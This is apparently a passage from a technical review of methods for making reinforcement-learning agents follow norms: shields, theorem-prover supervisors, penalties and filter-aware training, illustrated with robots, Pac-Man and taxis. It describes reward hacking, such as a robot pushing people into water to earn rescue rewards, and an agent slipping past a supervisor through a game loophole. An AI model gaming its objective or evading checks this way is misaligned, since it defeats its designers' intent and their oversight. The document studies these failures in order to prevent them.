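The advisor's program contains a module that translates duties into steps, based on what a human observer might plausibly expect. The networks never receive these translations. They learn from rewards, and the rescue network earns its reward when nobody is left in the water. As a result, each duty has two readings:

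| Duty | Advisor's reading | Network's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Do not push | Stay off an occupied bridge; if already on it, stop | Enter the bridge, but do not collide with anyone |
| Rescue | Take the shortest path to whoever fell in first | Take the nearest person first and empty the water as fast as possible |

The rules are the same under both readings, so an overseer who inspects only the symbolic layer will find nothing wrong. The advisor still objects to the robot's behaviour, and the criticism is directed at rules that were already correct.

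The two readings of rescue differ most visibly when the robot pushes a pedestrian into the water on its way to a drowning person. The pedestrian is now the nearest person in the water, so the robot rescues them first. Dargasz finds this order reasonable in the scenario, but it weakens the case for the push. The duty to reach the original victim quickly justified the collision, and pulling the pedestrian out takes at least one step. If the pedestrian was about to move on, the original victim waits at least as long as if the robot had paused to let the pedestrian pass. A more specific rule could tell the robot whom to rescue first, but somebody would still have to train a network to carry it out.

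Dargasz deliberately rewards the robot when no one is in the water. Rewarding each rescue, the obvious alternative, would probably teach the robot to push people in so that it could rescue them. This would be *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

Rewarding each rescue can give the robot an incentive to push people into the water. Suppose a drowning person is six steps away and the discount factor is 0.9, as in the experiments. A direct rescue on the sixth step is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Now suppose the robot can push in a pedestrian on its first step, pull them out on its second and reach the original victim one step late. With a reward of 1 per rescue, it earns 0.9 + 0.9⁶, or about 1.43. If it is rewarded only for emptying the water, it earns about 0.53, which is less than it would earn from the direct rescue.

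The chosen reward includes no penalty for pushing, so when nobody is in the water, the agent's fastest way to earn reward may be to push somebody in and pull them out. The two-layer design protects against this because the rescue network takes control only when somebody is already in the water.

Another problem with the printed formula is that it would reward the robot when the last victim drowned. Dargasz says the robot gets the reward once everybody has been rescued, but the formula requires only that nobody remain in the water, and the simulation moves drowned people off the map. The program probably distinguishes the two outcomes, since the robot's rescue returns were lower on a map where drowning was more likely.

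Dargasz considers two ways to avoid writing rewards by hand. One is to learn the reward from human feedback, so that the same advisor shapes both the rules and the behaviour. The other is to state the duty as a logical formula and derive the reward from it. Human feedback would keep the robot closer to what the advisor means, while a formula might allow better strategies than the advisor had thought of.

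### Turning a formula into a reward

The usual language for such formulas is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. "Never push anyone" becomes G ¬*pushed*, and "eventually rescue the person" becomes F *rescued*. The best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula. The standard method is to convert the formula into an automaton that tracks progress, attach rewards to the automaton's transitions, and run an ordinary learning algorithm.

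In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues examined whether this conversion preserves the best policy. They required every policy that maximises the reward to also maximise the chance of satisfying the formula. This must hold for all transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them in advance.

For "eventually", they proved that no discounted reward meets this requirement. For example, an agent might have two routes to a person who is stuck but can't drown. One reaches them on the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. The other takes 20 steps but is certain to succeed, so it is better according to the formula. With a reward of 1 for the rescue and a discount factor of 0.9, however, the risky route is worth 0.9 and the certain one only 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. Raising the discount factor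 to 0.999 fixes this case, since the certain route is then worth 0.98. But if the certain route takes 200 steps, its value falls to 0.82 and the risky one is again worth more.

For any reward and discount factor the designer chooses, some environment is slow enough to reverse the preference. This holds even if the reward can depend on the agent's entire history, and the proof can be adapted to safety properties. For any particular environment, some discount factor is high enough to prevent the reversal, but the designer needs the transition probabilities to know how high. This is not an objection to discounting when the duty is to rescue people as quickly as possible, because delay then makes the outcome worse.

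Averaging rewards over an infinite run, instead of discounting them, solves part of the problem. If the robot receives a reward of 1 on every step after a rescue, or on every step until its first push, the expected average is exactly the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for reaching a goal and for safety, but not for every recurring duty.

A standing duty to get people out whenever they are stuck is one such case. It requires that whenever somebody is stuck, there is later a moment when nobody is, which is equivalent to requiring infinitely many moments when nobody is stuck. Alur and colleagues proved that no *abstract reward machine*, a finite automaton that assigns rewards using only the labels, can capture "infinitely often" in every environment through average reward. One policy might clear the water very rarely but always do so again,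 which satisfies the duty but may earn a low average. Another might keep the water clear almost all the time but carry a small risk of failing forever. The average can favour the second policy, although it is less likely to satisfy the duty.

A small error about the environment can also greatly change the probability of satisfying a rule. If crossing a bridge carries no risk of pushing someone, a robot that crosses forever satisfies "never push" with probability 1. If each crossing carries an independent one-in-a-million risk, the robot is almost certain to push someone eventually, and the probability of satisfying the rule falls to 0. The discounted reward barely changes. Alur and colleagues used this sensitivity to prove that no step-by-step conversion of safety formulas into discounted rewards can guarantee, in every environment, that a policy close enough to the best reward is also close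 to the best for the formula.

Learning directly from the formula instead of from rewards doesn't remove the difficulty. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines when an algorithm can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of trials that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. It proves that this guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if a fixed, finite number of steps is always enough to decide whether a course of events satisfies the formula. Formulas that use "eventually" or "always" normally don't meet this condition.

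Their example uses two environments. In one, action 1 has a small probability *p* of leading to a good state, action 2 has the same probability of leading to a bad state, and otherwise nothing happens. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. Until the learner sees one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which action is the good one. The chance of seeing one in *N* attempts is at most

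$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With *p* at one in a million and 10,000 attempts, this is about 1%. More attempts help, but for any fixed number of attempts, a small enough *p* will defeat the learner. The same example works for both "eventually reach the good state" and "never reach the bad state".

These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that training will fail on a particular map. Alur and colleagues report that many of the existing methods work well in experiments. Dargasz's simulations also avoid the infinite horizon by ending each episode after 100 steps, so whether anybody was pushed in that time is always decidable. A robot that works indefinitely has no such cut-off. Its designers can impose a deadline or assume something about the environment, such as a minimum probability for every possible transition. A deadline makes learning tractable but changes the duty, for example from "out of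 the water eventually" to "out of the water within 15 steps".

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) addresses how to refine the formulas automatically. But a formula, like a reward, can leave out part of the duty. A robot that keeps throwing people into the water and pulling them out satisfies "whenever somebody is in the water, they eventually get out", so another formula is needed to forbid the throwing.

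## How the policy is made to comply

Even after the designer defines what fulfils a duty, the learned policy still pursues its task, so the designer also needs a way to make it comply. A filter can block forbidden steps as they come up, or penalties during training can teach the policy to avoid them. The agent can also hand control to another network, or test its plans against the rules before carrying them out.

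### Shields

Before the agent starts work, a program computes a shield from a temporal-logic rule, such as G ¬*pushed*, and a simplified model of the states each action could lead to. The program starts with every state in which the rule has not been broken. It then repeatedly removes states where every available action could lead outside the remaining set, until no such states are left. From any state in the final set, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the set, whatever happens around it. At run time, the shield removes the actions that could lead outside the set, and the policy chooses from the rest.

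Because the deletion is repeated, a shield can act before danger is immediate. If two ghosts could trap Pac-Man in a corridor, the deletion removes the corridor from the set of safe states, and the shield stops him at the entrance. But the guarantee holds only for the model. If the model leaves out the possibility that pedestrians turn round, the shield will let the robot walk into one who does. A model that includes everything that could conceivably happen may leave no safe states, so some shields allow a small probability, chosen by someone, of reaching an unsafe state.

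Temporal logic also limits which norms a shield can enforce. Suppose a merchant must stay out of areas with bandits and, if they attack, must negotiate instead of fighting:

$$G\,\neg\textit{danger} \;\wedge\; G(\textit{attacked} \rightarrow \textit{negotiate})$$

Once the merchant enters a dangerous area, the formula is false whatever happens next, so the shield has no basis for choosing negotiation over a fight. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the logic, which cannot express an obligation that depends on the violation of another. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) gives a method for deriving temporal formulas from some sets of norms, but finds the logic too limited for normative reasoning in general.

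### The normative supervisor

At every step, the normative supervisor determines which actions comply, using a logic designed for norms. In the Pac-Man tests, its inputs are the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, the moves that the walls allow, and whether each ghost is "scared" and therefore edible. A translator turns these into facts for the theorem prover.

The translator also has to connect the norm to the moves. The norm says that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but his primitive actions are north, south, east, west and stop. *Constitutive norms*, which state that one thing counts as another, fill the gap. If Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a ghost is at (2, 5), the ghost could reach the tile north of him on its next move, so it counts as being within northern range. A further rule then applies:

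$$\textit{scared},\; \textit{inNorthRange},\; O(\neg\textit{eat}) \;\Rightarrow_O\; \neg\textit{North}$$

Under one rule, Pac-Man ought not to go north if a scared ghost is within range in that direction and he ought not to eat it. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it forbids the move even though the ghost may well go elsewhere. The theorem prover uses such rules to derive which moves the supervisor must remove. The translator generated only the rules relevant to the current positions, rarely more than 50, so the prover needed about a millisecond per step.

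If no move complies, the supervisor tests each one by assuming that it is obligatory and running the prover again. The score of a move is the number of rules that then apply minus the number that the assumption defeats:

$$\text{score} = \#\text{applied} - \#\text{defeated}$$

The policy chooses among the moves with the highest score. This way of finding the lesser evil ignores how serious a violation is. It also depends on how the programmer wrote the rules, because a prohibition entered as two rules counts twice.

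Neufeld and colleagues trained a policy on the game score alone for 250 games, so it learned to hunt scared ghosts. They then ran 1,000 test games under each set of rules in a maze with two ghosts that moved at random.

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
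| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 / 0.79 |
| Vegan, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan, and keep out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 / 0 |

The vegan rule cut the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 without appreciably reducing Pac-Man's wins. According to the supervisor's log, most of the remaining violations happened when two scared ghosts approached from opposite sides and left no compliant move. One ghost can also trap Pac-Man in a dead end, which happened once in 2,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues proved that these are the only two kinds of position in this game where Pac-Man cannot comply with the vegan rule.

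Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without the supervisor detecting a violation. Eating a power pellet scares the ghosts. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter the pellet's tile together, the game marks the ghost as scared before it determines which one eats the other, so Pac-Man eats the ghost. The ghost was not scared when Pac-Man chose the move, so no prohibition applied.

The last two rows of the table come from bans meant to prevent violations by keeping the ghosts from ever becoming scared. Both bans succeeded, but the wider one made some of the food unreachable, so Pac-Man could not win. The narrower one left winning possible, but it created new places for ghosts to trap him and blocked moves the policy relied on.

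Unlike a shield based on temporal logic, the supervisor can handle duties that apply only when another rule is broken. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do it standing still. In a recorded state with no compliant move, the supervisor then allowed only "stop", because going east or west would have broken both rules. They also tested permissions that depend on the past, by storing a lasting fact whenever Pac-Man ate a ghost. Under an "all-or-nothing" rule, the first violation lifted the ban for the rest of the game. Pac-Man then violated the ban in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards taught the policy to enter situations where it could not avoid the first violation. That risk is plausible, but a rise from 43 to 55 in 1,000 games could easily be chance.

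The original supervisor had trouble with obligations that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. It removed an action only if the prover could show that the action was forbidden. In Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, a merchant under attack must negotiate, and can do so by unloading its goods or, in one variation, by singing. Translating this into a duty to unload and a duty to sing creates a conflict, because the merchant can only do one thing at a time. Neufeld therefore changed the test. The program now adds the action to the facts, derives what follows, and looks for obligations whose content it cannot prove:

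$$\text{viol}(s,a) = \{\neg l : O(l) \text{ is provable and } l \text{ is not}\}$$

Unloading and singing both count as negotiating, so the program can prove that the merchant negotiates, and the program finds no violation. If the merchant fights, the program finds a violation. The supervisor's logic still cannot handle obligations with a temporal structure, such as deadlines.

### Penalties during training

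A filter changes what the agent does but leaves the policy's estimates unchanged, so the policy never learns to avoid traps. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) instead uses the theorem prover during training, a method called *norm-guided reinforcement learning*. After each action, the agent receives its usual task reward and a second reward, which is −1 if the prover finds the action forbidden and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a separate estimate from each reward, Q*ₓ* for the task and Q*ₙ* for the norms.

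The agent can combine the two estimates by *lexicographic selection*. It first keeps only the actions with the highest Q*ₙ* (the fewest expected violations), then picks the one with the highest Q*ₓ*. Alternatively, it can maximise a weighted sum, Q*ₓ* + *w*Q*ₙ*.

Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best. A penalty of −10 instead of −1 multiplies every value of Q*ₙ* by ten and leaves their order unchanged. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how large to make the penalty when using lexicographic selection, but choosing *w* in a weighted sum amounts to the same decision.

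The first test used a miniature Pac-Man game on a five-by-three grid with one ghost. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it over 1,000. The ban on eating the ghost was indirect. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Both ways of combining the estimates produced the same results.

| Training | Supervisor during tests | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
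|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone eliminated about five-sixths of the violations. The supervisor alone eliminated all of them, but Pac-Man won far fewer games. Using both gave the best results. Pac-Man ate only one ghost, in another accident with the power pellet. The policy had learned to work within the rules, and the supervisor caught the violations that training had missed.

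Neufeld also tried the method on the larger maze, which has too many states to list, so the agent has to estimate returns from a few features. The lexicographic agent stood still from the start of the game, because not moving carried no risk of a violation and under strict priority even a slight risk outweighs the entire task. An agent using a weighted sum played normally and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 for an ordinary agent with the supervisor and 21 for a weighted-sum agent with the supervisor. The gap between 34 and 43 is too small to show which method is better alone, but combining them clearly improves on using only the supervisor.

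The agent's features also limit what it can learn from penalties. When Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the norm-guided agent kept avoiding both, because its features recorded only how many ghosts were nearby. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature and retrained the agent, it ate 813 blue ghosts in 1,000 games, but also 20 orange ones.

### Counting violations

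The original penalty is the same for every non-compliant action, so the agent learns nothing about what to do when it can't comply. Neufeld demonstrated this with the merchant, which collects wood and ore and carries them across a map to market. It has to avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attack it there, negotiate by giving up its goods. The only route leads through one dangerous area. The norm-guided merchant avoided a second dangerous area that it didn't need to enter, but it fought when attacked in the first. Being in the area was already a violation, so fighting and negotiating brought the same penalty, and fighting let it keep its goods.

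Neufeld solves this by counting violations and using the count to break ties. The agent keeps the actions with the highest Q*ₙ*, narrows them to those that break the fewest norms in the current state, and takes the one with the highest Q*ₓ*. Fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one, so the merchant now unloads.

Neufeld proved that a policy of this kind minimises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, v_t$$

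where *vₜ* is 1 if the agent violates at least one norm at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The agent may therefore break a norm now to avoid breaking norms later. On another map, the merchant entered a dangerous area voluntarily because the alternative route led through two more. A filter that examined one step at a time would have ruled this out.

However, the sum counts steps with violations, so a step that breaks five norms adds the same amount as a step that breaks one. The number of norms broken matters only when actions have equal values of Q*ₙ*. Discounting can also distort the comparison. With γ = 0.9, two violations seven and eight steps away have a combined weight of 0.9⁷ + 0.9⁸, or about 0.91, so the agent would prefer them to a single violation now, which has a weight of 1. The proof also assumes that the agent has learned Q*ₙ* correctly, but training only approximates it.

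Calling a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld also computed the number of violations in advance for every combination of relevant labels and actions and stored the results in a table. For the merchant, building the table took 484 milliseconds and cut training time by more than 99%. The method suits small sets of labels because each additional label doubles the size of the table. Twenty labels and five actions require more than five million entries.

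*Restraining bolts*, named after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*, address duties that extend over time. A bolt pairs a temporal formula about finite histories with a reward for satisfying it. An automaton tracks the history's progress towards satisfying or violating the formula, and the learner receives the automaton's state along with its own observations. A bolt could, for example, require the bridge robot to report a collision within five steps. But the bolt enforces this duty through an added reward, so the robot may learn to skip the report if that reward is too small compared with the task reward.

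### Stakeholders as judges

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz keeps the two estimates of norm-guided learning but replaces the theorem prover with arguments from several stakeholders. The architecture, π-NoCCHIO, models each stakeholder with an avatar. After every step, a judging program extracts facts from the new state, and the avatars turn these facts into arguments about whether each norm applies. As in Jiminy, formal argumentation determines which arguments survive. The judging program then returns −1 for each applicable norm that the agent has broken.

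Suppose an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road beside a nearly empty car park. The general norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues for an exception because the vehicle is a taxi, but the law enforcement avatar defeats this exception by pointing to the free parking spaces. The ban therefore applies, and the taxi receives a penalty.

The judge evaluates the state that the agent reaches, so the avatars don't have to argue about how likely an outcome was. The agent learns the probabilities by averaging over many attempts. After training, it no longer needs the avatars, and the stakeholders can keep their reasoning private. If there is an accident, investigators can reconnect the avatars to find out which norms applied. But while they are disconnected, nothing stops a policy that has learned badly. Alcaraz also recommends not discounting future violations when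 a task has a fixed end, which removes the distortion that affects the merchant.

The tests took place on a ten-by-ten grid of roads, pavements and walls, where a taxi must pick up a passenger and drive to a building. It chooses a direction and a speed at each step. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, and the last two have exceptions. One passenger waits on the road. Another waits at a parking place, which costs the taxi five points for the customer's extra walk. Alcaraz trained the agents for two million steps in each of the first two worlds:

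- In Taxi-A, the best possible score without a violation is 79. The agents scored 77, losing two points because they couldn't tell when the time of day was about to change.
- In Taxi-B, which has no time penalty until the taxi has a passenger, they reached the maximum of 140.5 without a violation, although they did so partly by waiting for an exception to the speed limit.
- In Taxi-C, an operator's override could randomly reinstate the speed limit, and the agents learned to obey it.
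- Taxi-D offers a short cut across one pavement tile, to test how strictly an agent follows the norms.

The short cut separates two selection methods. Ordinary lexicographic selection never trades a violation for a better score. Alcaraz's alternative, *δ-lexicographic selection*, keeps every action whose expected violations come within a margin δ of the best:

$$\{a : Q_V(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_V(s,a') - \delta\}$$

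Q*ᵥ* is the estimate for violations. Suppose three actions have Q*ᵥ* values of 0, −1 and −0.2, and would earn 10, 20 and 15 points. The strict method picks the first. With a margin of δ = 0.3, the agent also considers the third and picks it because it earns more. A small margin also prevents tiny errors in the estimates from deciding the choice. Such errors could otherwise upset Neufeld's tie-breaking too.

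In Taxi-D, an agent with δ = 1 took the short cut and earned more, but committed one violation. The strict agent presumably kept to the road, although the thesis describes it as staying "on the pavement", which must be a slip. The margin applies again at every step, so it does not limit the total number of violations. If the estimates assume that the agent will comply from the next step on, a margin of 1 could allow one violation after another.

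These results show that the training loop can work on small grids. They are weaker evidence of its reliability or advantages, because Alcaraz compared only the two selection methods, without testing an ordinary learner or a filter on the same maps, and judged each agent's final behaviour from a separate run.

### Handing control to another network

Dargasz's reason-based agent uses separate policies for delivery and rescue. It switches to its rescue network whenever the duty of rescue is binding, and returns to the delivery policy once nobody is in the water.

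The switch happens however valuable the parcel is, but whether the rescue succeeds depends on how well the network has learned. Each moral goal needs its own network, and goals are hard to combine. Because each network selects exactly one step, two goals conflict in every state where their networks select different steps. A robot with duties to rescue somebody and to call an ambulance would have to treat these as a dilemma, even if it had time to do one after the other.

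Neufeld and colleagues took the vegan Pac-Man game from Noothigattu and colleagues, whose agent also switches between policies, one that pursues the score and one that respects the ban on eating ghosts. That agent ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games and scored about 1,269, roughly as well as the agents with the supervisor. Neufeld observes that one can see when it changes policies, but each policy remains opaque. The reason-based agent is easier to follow in one respect, because an overseer can read the rule that triggers the switch.

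### Checking plans before acting

The supervisor examines one step at a time, and a shield needs a model that somebody has supplied. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, instead check plans several steps long against a *world model*, a network that has learned to predict what will happen after an action. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is off limits. The control loop runs as follows:

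1. The world model compresses the current camera image into a vector.
2. A planner builds a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long, and the world model predicts the vector that would result from each push.
3. Small networks called probes read the cube's position from the predicted vectors.
4. The program discards any branch in which the predicted position is illegal under the current rules.
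5. The planner returns the first remaining plan that reaches the goal or, if none does, the one that ends closest to it.
6. The arm carries out the first push, and the loop starts again.

The rules use the same family of logic as the normative supervisor, so they can include exceptions and duties that follow a violation. When a sign turns yellow, the robot must first take the cube to a yellow cell, much like a visitor checking in at a gate. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the robot may cross. If not, it turns red and the robot must stop. Another rule covers a cube that is already in the centre:

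$$\textit{cube} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{in\_cell}(4) \otimes \textit{exit\_cell}(4)$$

The symbol ⊗ means "failing that", so the agent must keep the cube out of cell 4 or, failing that, get it out. The planner carries out the second duty by making the nearest legal cell its new goal.

Waldner and colleagues ran eight tasks with 50 variations each. An agent that discarded branches its model predicted to be illegal kept the whole cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as an agent that planned without the rules. It completed 66.2% of its tasks. Adding a safety margin for perception errors raised compliance to 88.7% and also raised task success. Even with the margin, the agent broke the rules in about one run in nine. It can still choose an illegal plan when its model wrongly predicts that the plan is legal.

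The planner can also enforce only rules that its programmers can turn into a test on predicted states. "Keep out of the centre cell" may apply to the middle of the cube or to its entire footprint. It may also apply only at the end of each push or along the whole path, since a cube that starts and ends a push legally can still clip a forbidden corner on the way. The planner predicts only three pushes ahead, so it cannot detect violations beyond that.

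Waldner and colleagues also built an agent that keeps illegal branches but adds a penalty for each violation, by default equivalent to 6.7 centimetres of distance from the goal. It uses the same rules and predictions, but crosses the forbidden cell whenever doing so moves the cube far enough towards the goal to offset the penalty. The rules still determine what is illegal, but whether the robot obeys them depends on how large a penalty somebody set.

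## When the rules block what the policy has learned

An agent with the right rules and a filter that enforces them can still fail at its task. This happens when the rules permit a route that the policy has never learned to take. The agent breaks no rules, but it stops making progress.

A failure counts as a disagreement between the rules and the policy only if the rules permit some route to the goal. Neufeld and colleagues tested a rule that banned Pac-Man from the areas around the power pellets. This case doesn't qualify, because the ban put some of the food out of reach and no amount of training could have changed that.

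### The blocked bridge

The clearest case is Dargasz's map with two bridges, where a person permanently blocks the left one. Without the filter, the delivery policy learned to cross the left bridge when it started in the upper left, because that route was the shortest and the delivery reward doesn't discourage pushing people.

Dargasz then switched the filter on and ran 1,000 test episodes from that position. The robot kept trying to enter the left bridge, so it never delivered the parcel or pushed anyone. A second policy, trained with the filter on, took the right bridge and delivered the parcel in all 1,000 episodes, again without pushing anyone.

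Every episode started from the same position with the same immobile person, so the test is close to one case repeated 1,000 times. It shows that the failure can happen and that training under the filter can fix it, but it doesn't measure how common the failure is.

Pac-Man's failure was less complete. Under the narrower ban, which covered only the power-pellet tiles, he could still win without breaking a rule, but he did so in only 13.9% of games. Neufeld and colleagues blame both the four extra traps that the ban created and the policy, which did not account for the moves he could no longer make. When the supervisor removed the policy's highest-ranked move, the next was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man then stood still until the ghosts' positions changed enough for the policy to select another move, and sometimes a ghost ate him first. It is unclear how many losses each cause explains. The plain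 ban on eating ghosts had barely affected how often he won, presumably because it left most of his usual routes open.

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni attribute the problem to keeping the policy completely separate from the normative reasoning, which prevents the agent from thinking ahead.

### Why the best remaining step can be a bad one

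In one example, the robot is at the entrance to the left bridge, a delivery earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot would deliver the parcel on the fourth step by going south across the bridge, or on the tenth by first stepping east and going round by the right bridge.

| Next step | Estimate learned without the filter | Correct value with the filter on |
|---|---|---|
| South, onto the left bridge | 0.73 | not available |
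| Idle | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| East, towards the right bridge | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The filter removes the step south, so the policy takes the best remaining action, which is to idle. Its estimate for idling is 0.66 because, during training, a robot that idled here could cross the left bridge immediately afterwards. The robot can no longer do that, but the estimate is still based on it. Nothing on the map changes while the robot idles, so it idles again.

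Taking away the option to idle wouldn't help. The robot would go one tile east, where its estimates are 0.66 for turning back and 0.53 for going on, so it would turn back.

In Q-learning, the difference comes down to which actions the estimates allow for in the next state *s*′. Let *A* be the set of all actions and *A*_perm(*s*′) the set of actions that the filter permits there. Ordinary training aims for

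$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

while planning under the restriction requires

$$Q_{\text{perm}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{\text{perm}}(s')} Q_{\text{perm}}(s',a')\Big]$$

A filter added after training blocks some of the robot's actions but doesn't change its value estimates, so the robot still chooses as if every action will be available on the next step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes an update that counts only permitted future actions, for agents that are limited to permitted actions during training.

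Robotics engineers use the term *chattering* for a similar problem, in which a controller keeps issuing commands that would violate a constraint and a filter keeps correcting them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) demonstrated the problem on a small drone that had to follow a set path. A controller trained without the filter tracked the path poorly once the filter was on. One trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and tracked the path better.

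### What to record after an override

Training under a filter raises a new problem if the filter acts after the policy has chosen, as GRACE's Guard does. The agent proposes one action and executes another. A learning algorithm works from records of the form (state, action, next state, reward), so somebody has to decide which action to enter. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. Write *a* for the proposed action, *ã* for the executed one and *r* for the reward that followed:

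| What the learner records | Record |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | (*s*, *a*, *s*′, *r*) |
| Proposed action with a penalty | (*s*, *a*, *s*′, *r* − penalty) |
| Executed action | (*s*, *ã*, *s*′, *r*) |
| Both | the second and third records |

The choice matters at the blocked bridge, for example when the robot already has the estimates from the unfiltered training and continues to learn with the filter on, and the filter replaces "south" with "idle".

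If the learner records the *proposed action*, it learns that going south leaves the robot where it was. The estimate for "south" falls towards 0.35, the same as for idling, and the robot eventually goes east. But this depends on which action the filter substitutes. If the filter replaced "south" with "east", the two proposals would have the same value, 0.39. The robot could then keep proposing "south", towards the pedestrian, and the filter would keep redirecting it to the other bridge.

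A *penalty* for proposing a blocked step breaks this tie. With a penalty of 0.1, proposing "south" is worth 0.29 and proposing "east" is still worth 0.39, so the robot learns to propose the permitted step.

If the learner records only the *executed action*, it never updates its old estimate of 0.73 for "south". That estimate keeps the estimates for idling and going east high, so the robot stays stuck. A robot would not have this problem if all its estimates started at zero, or if its updates considered only permitted actions.

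Recording *both* corrects the estimate for "south" and also gives the learner an accurate record of what the robot did.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four options on a simulated drone that had to hold its position in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. They tested one filter that replaced a forbidden action with a randomly chosen permitted one, and another that replaced it with the closest permitted one. With both filters, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. It also beat the average of the agents trained without a filter.

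Recording the executed action, alone or as part of "both", helped when the filter substituted the closest permitted action and hurt when it substituted a random one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the policy is less likely to have chosen a random replacement itself. This is a particular problem for *on-policy* algorithms, which assume that their data come from the current policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the executed action only when using *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from other policies' behaviour.

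Holding a drone steady doesn't require finding a second route, so these results may not apply to the blocked bridge. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that penalties could fail in other environments, for instance through reward hacking.

The size of the penalty can carry information too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) examines *action aliasing*, in which a filter maps several forbidden actions to the same permitted one. If the speed limit is 1, proposals of 3 and 5 both become 1 and have the same result, so the learner can't tell which was closer to being acceptable. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction:

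$$r - \alpha \,\lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2$$

The penalty is now 4α for proposing 3 and 16α for proposing 5, so the learner benefits from proposing a lower speed even if that speed is still over the limit. Someone still has to choose α. The formula also needs a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for speeds but not for actions like "south" and "idle".

### What happens when the filter is removed

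A policy that trains behind a filter may never experience the consequences of its own bad proposals. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured how much it then depends on the filter. Their simulated agent has to reach a goal in a flat world without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter adjusts the agent's velocity just enough to keep it safe, and the penalty applies when the agent proposes an unsafe velocity. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts:

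| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Both policies trained with the filter were almost perfect when it was on. With the filter off, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained without any filter, probably because the unfiltered policy had collided with things during training and learned from it.

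Yang and colleagues conclude that training with both lets a policy internalise the constraints and work without a filter, and they ran such policies on a humanoid robot. In the table, though, nearly all of that benefit comes from the penalty, and the gap between 91.9% and 92.7% could be chance. The gap widened to about four points when they added random disturbances to the agent's movement, so the filter may help the policy cope with uncertainty. The filter also prevented collisions during training. Even after training with both, the policy failed in 7.3% of layouts without the filter and in 1% with it.

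*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a filter guarantees the safety of the filtered action but not of the policy underneath, so the filter has to stay. Deleting a rule from a hybrid agent is therefore riskier than it looks. An overseer who mistakenly removes the ban on pushing may be left with a policy that has never learned to avoid people.

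### Does training under the filter solve the problem?

If the filter stays on, there is a strong case that it does. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat the filter as part of the world. The policy may propose anything, and the filter φ determines what happens:

$$P_\varphi(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, \varphi(s,a))$$

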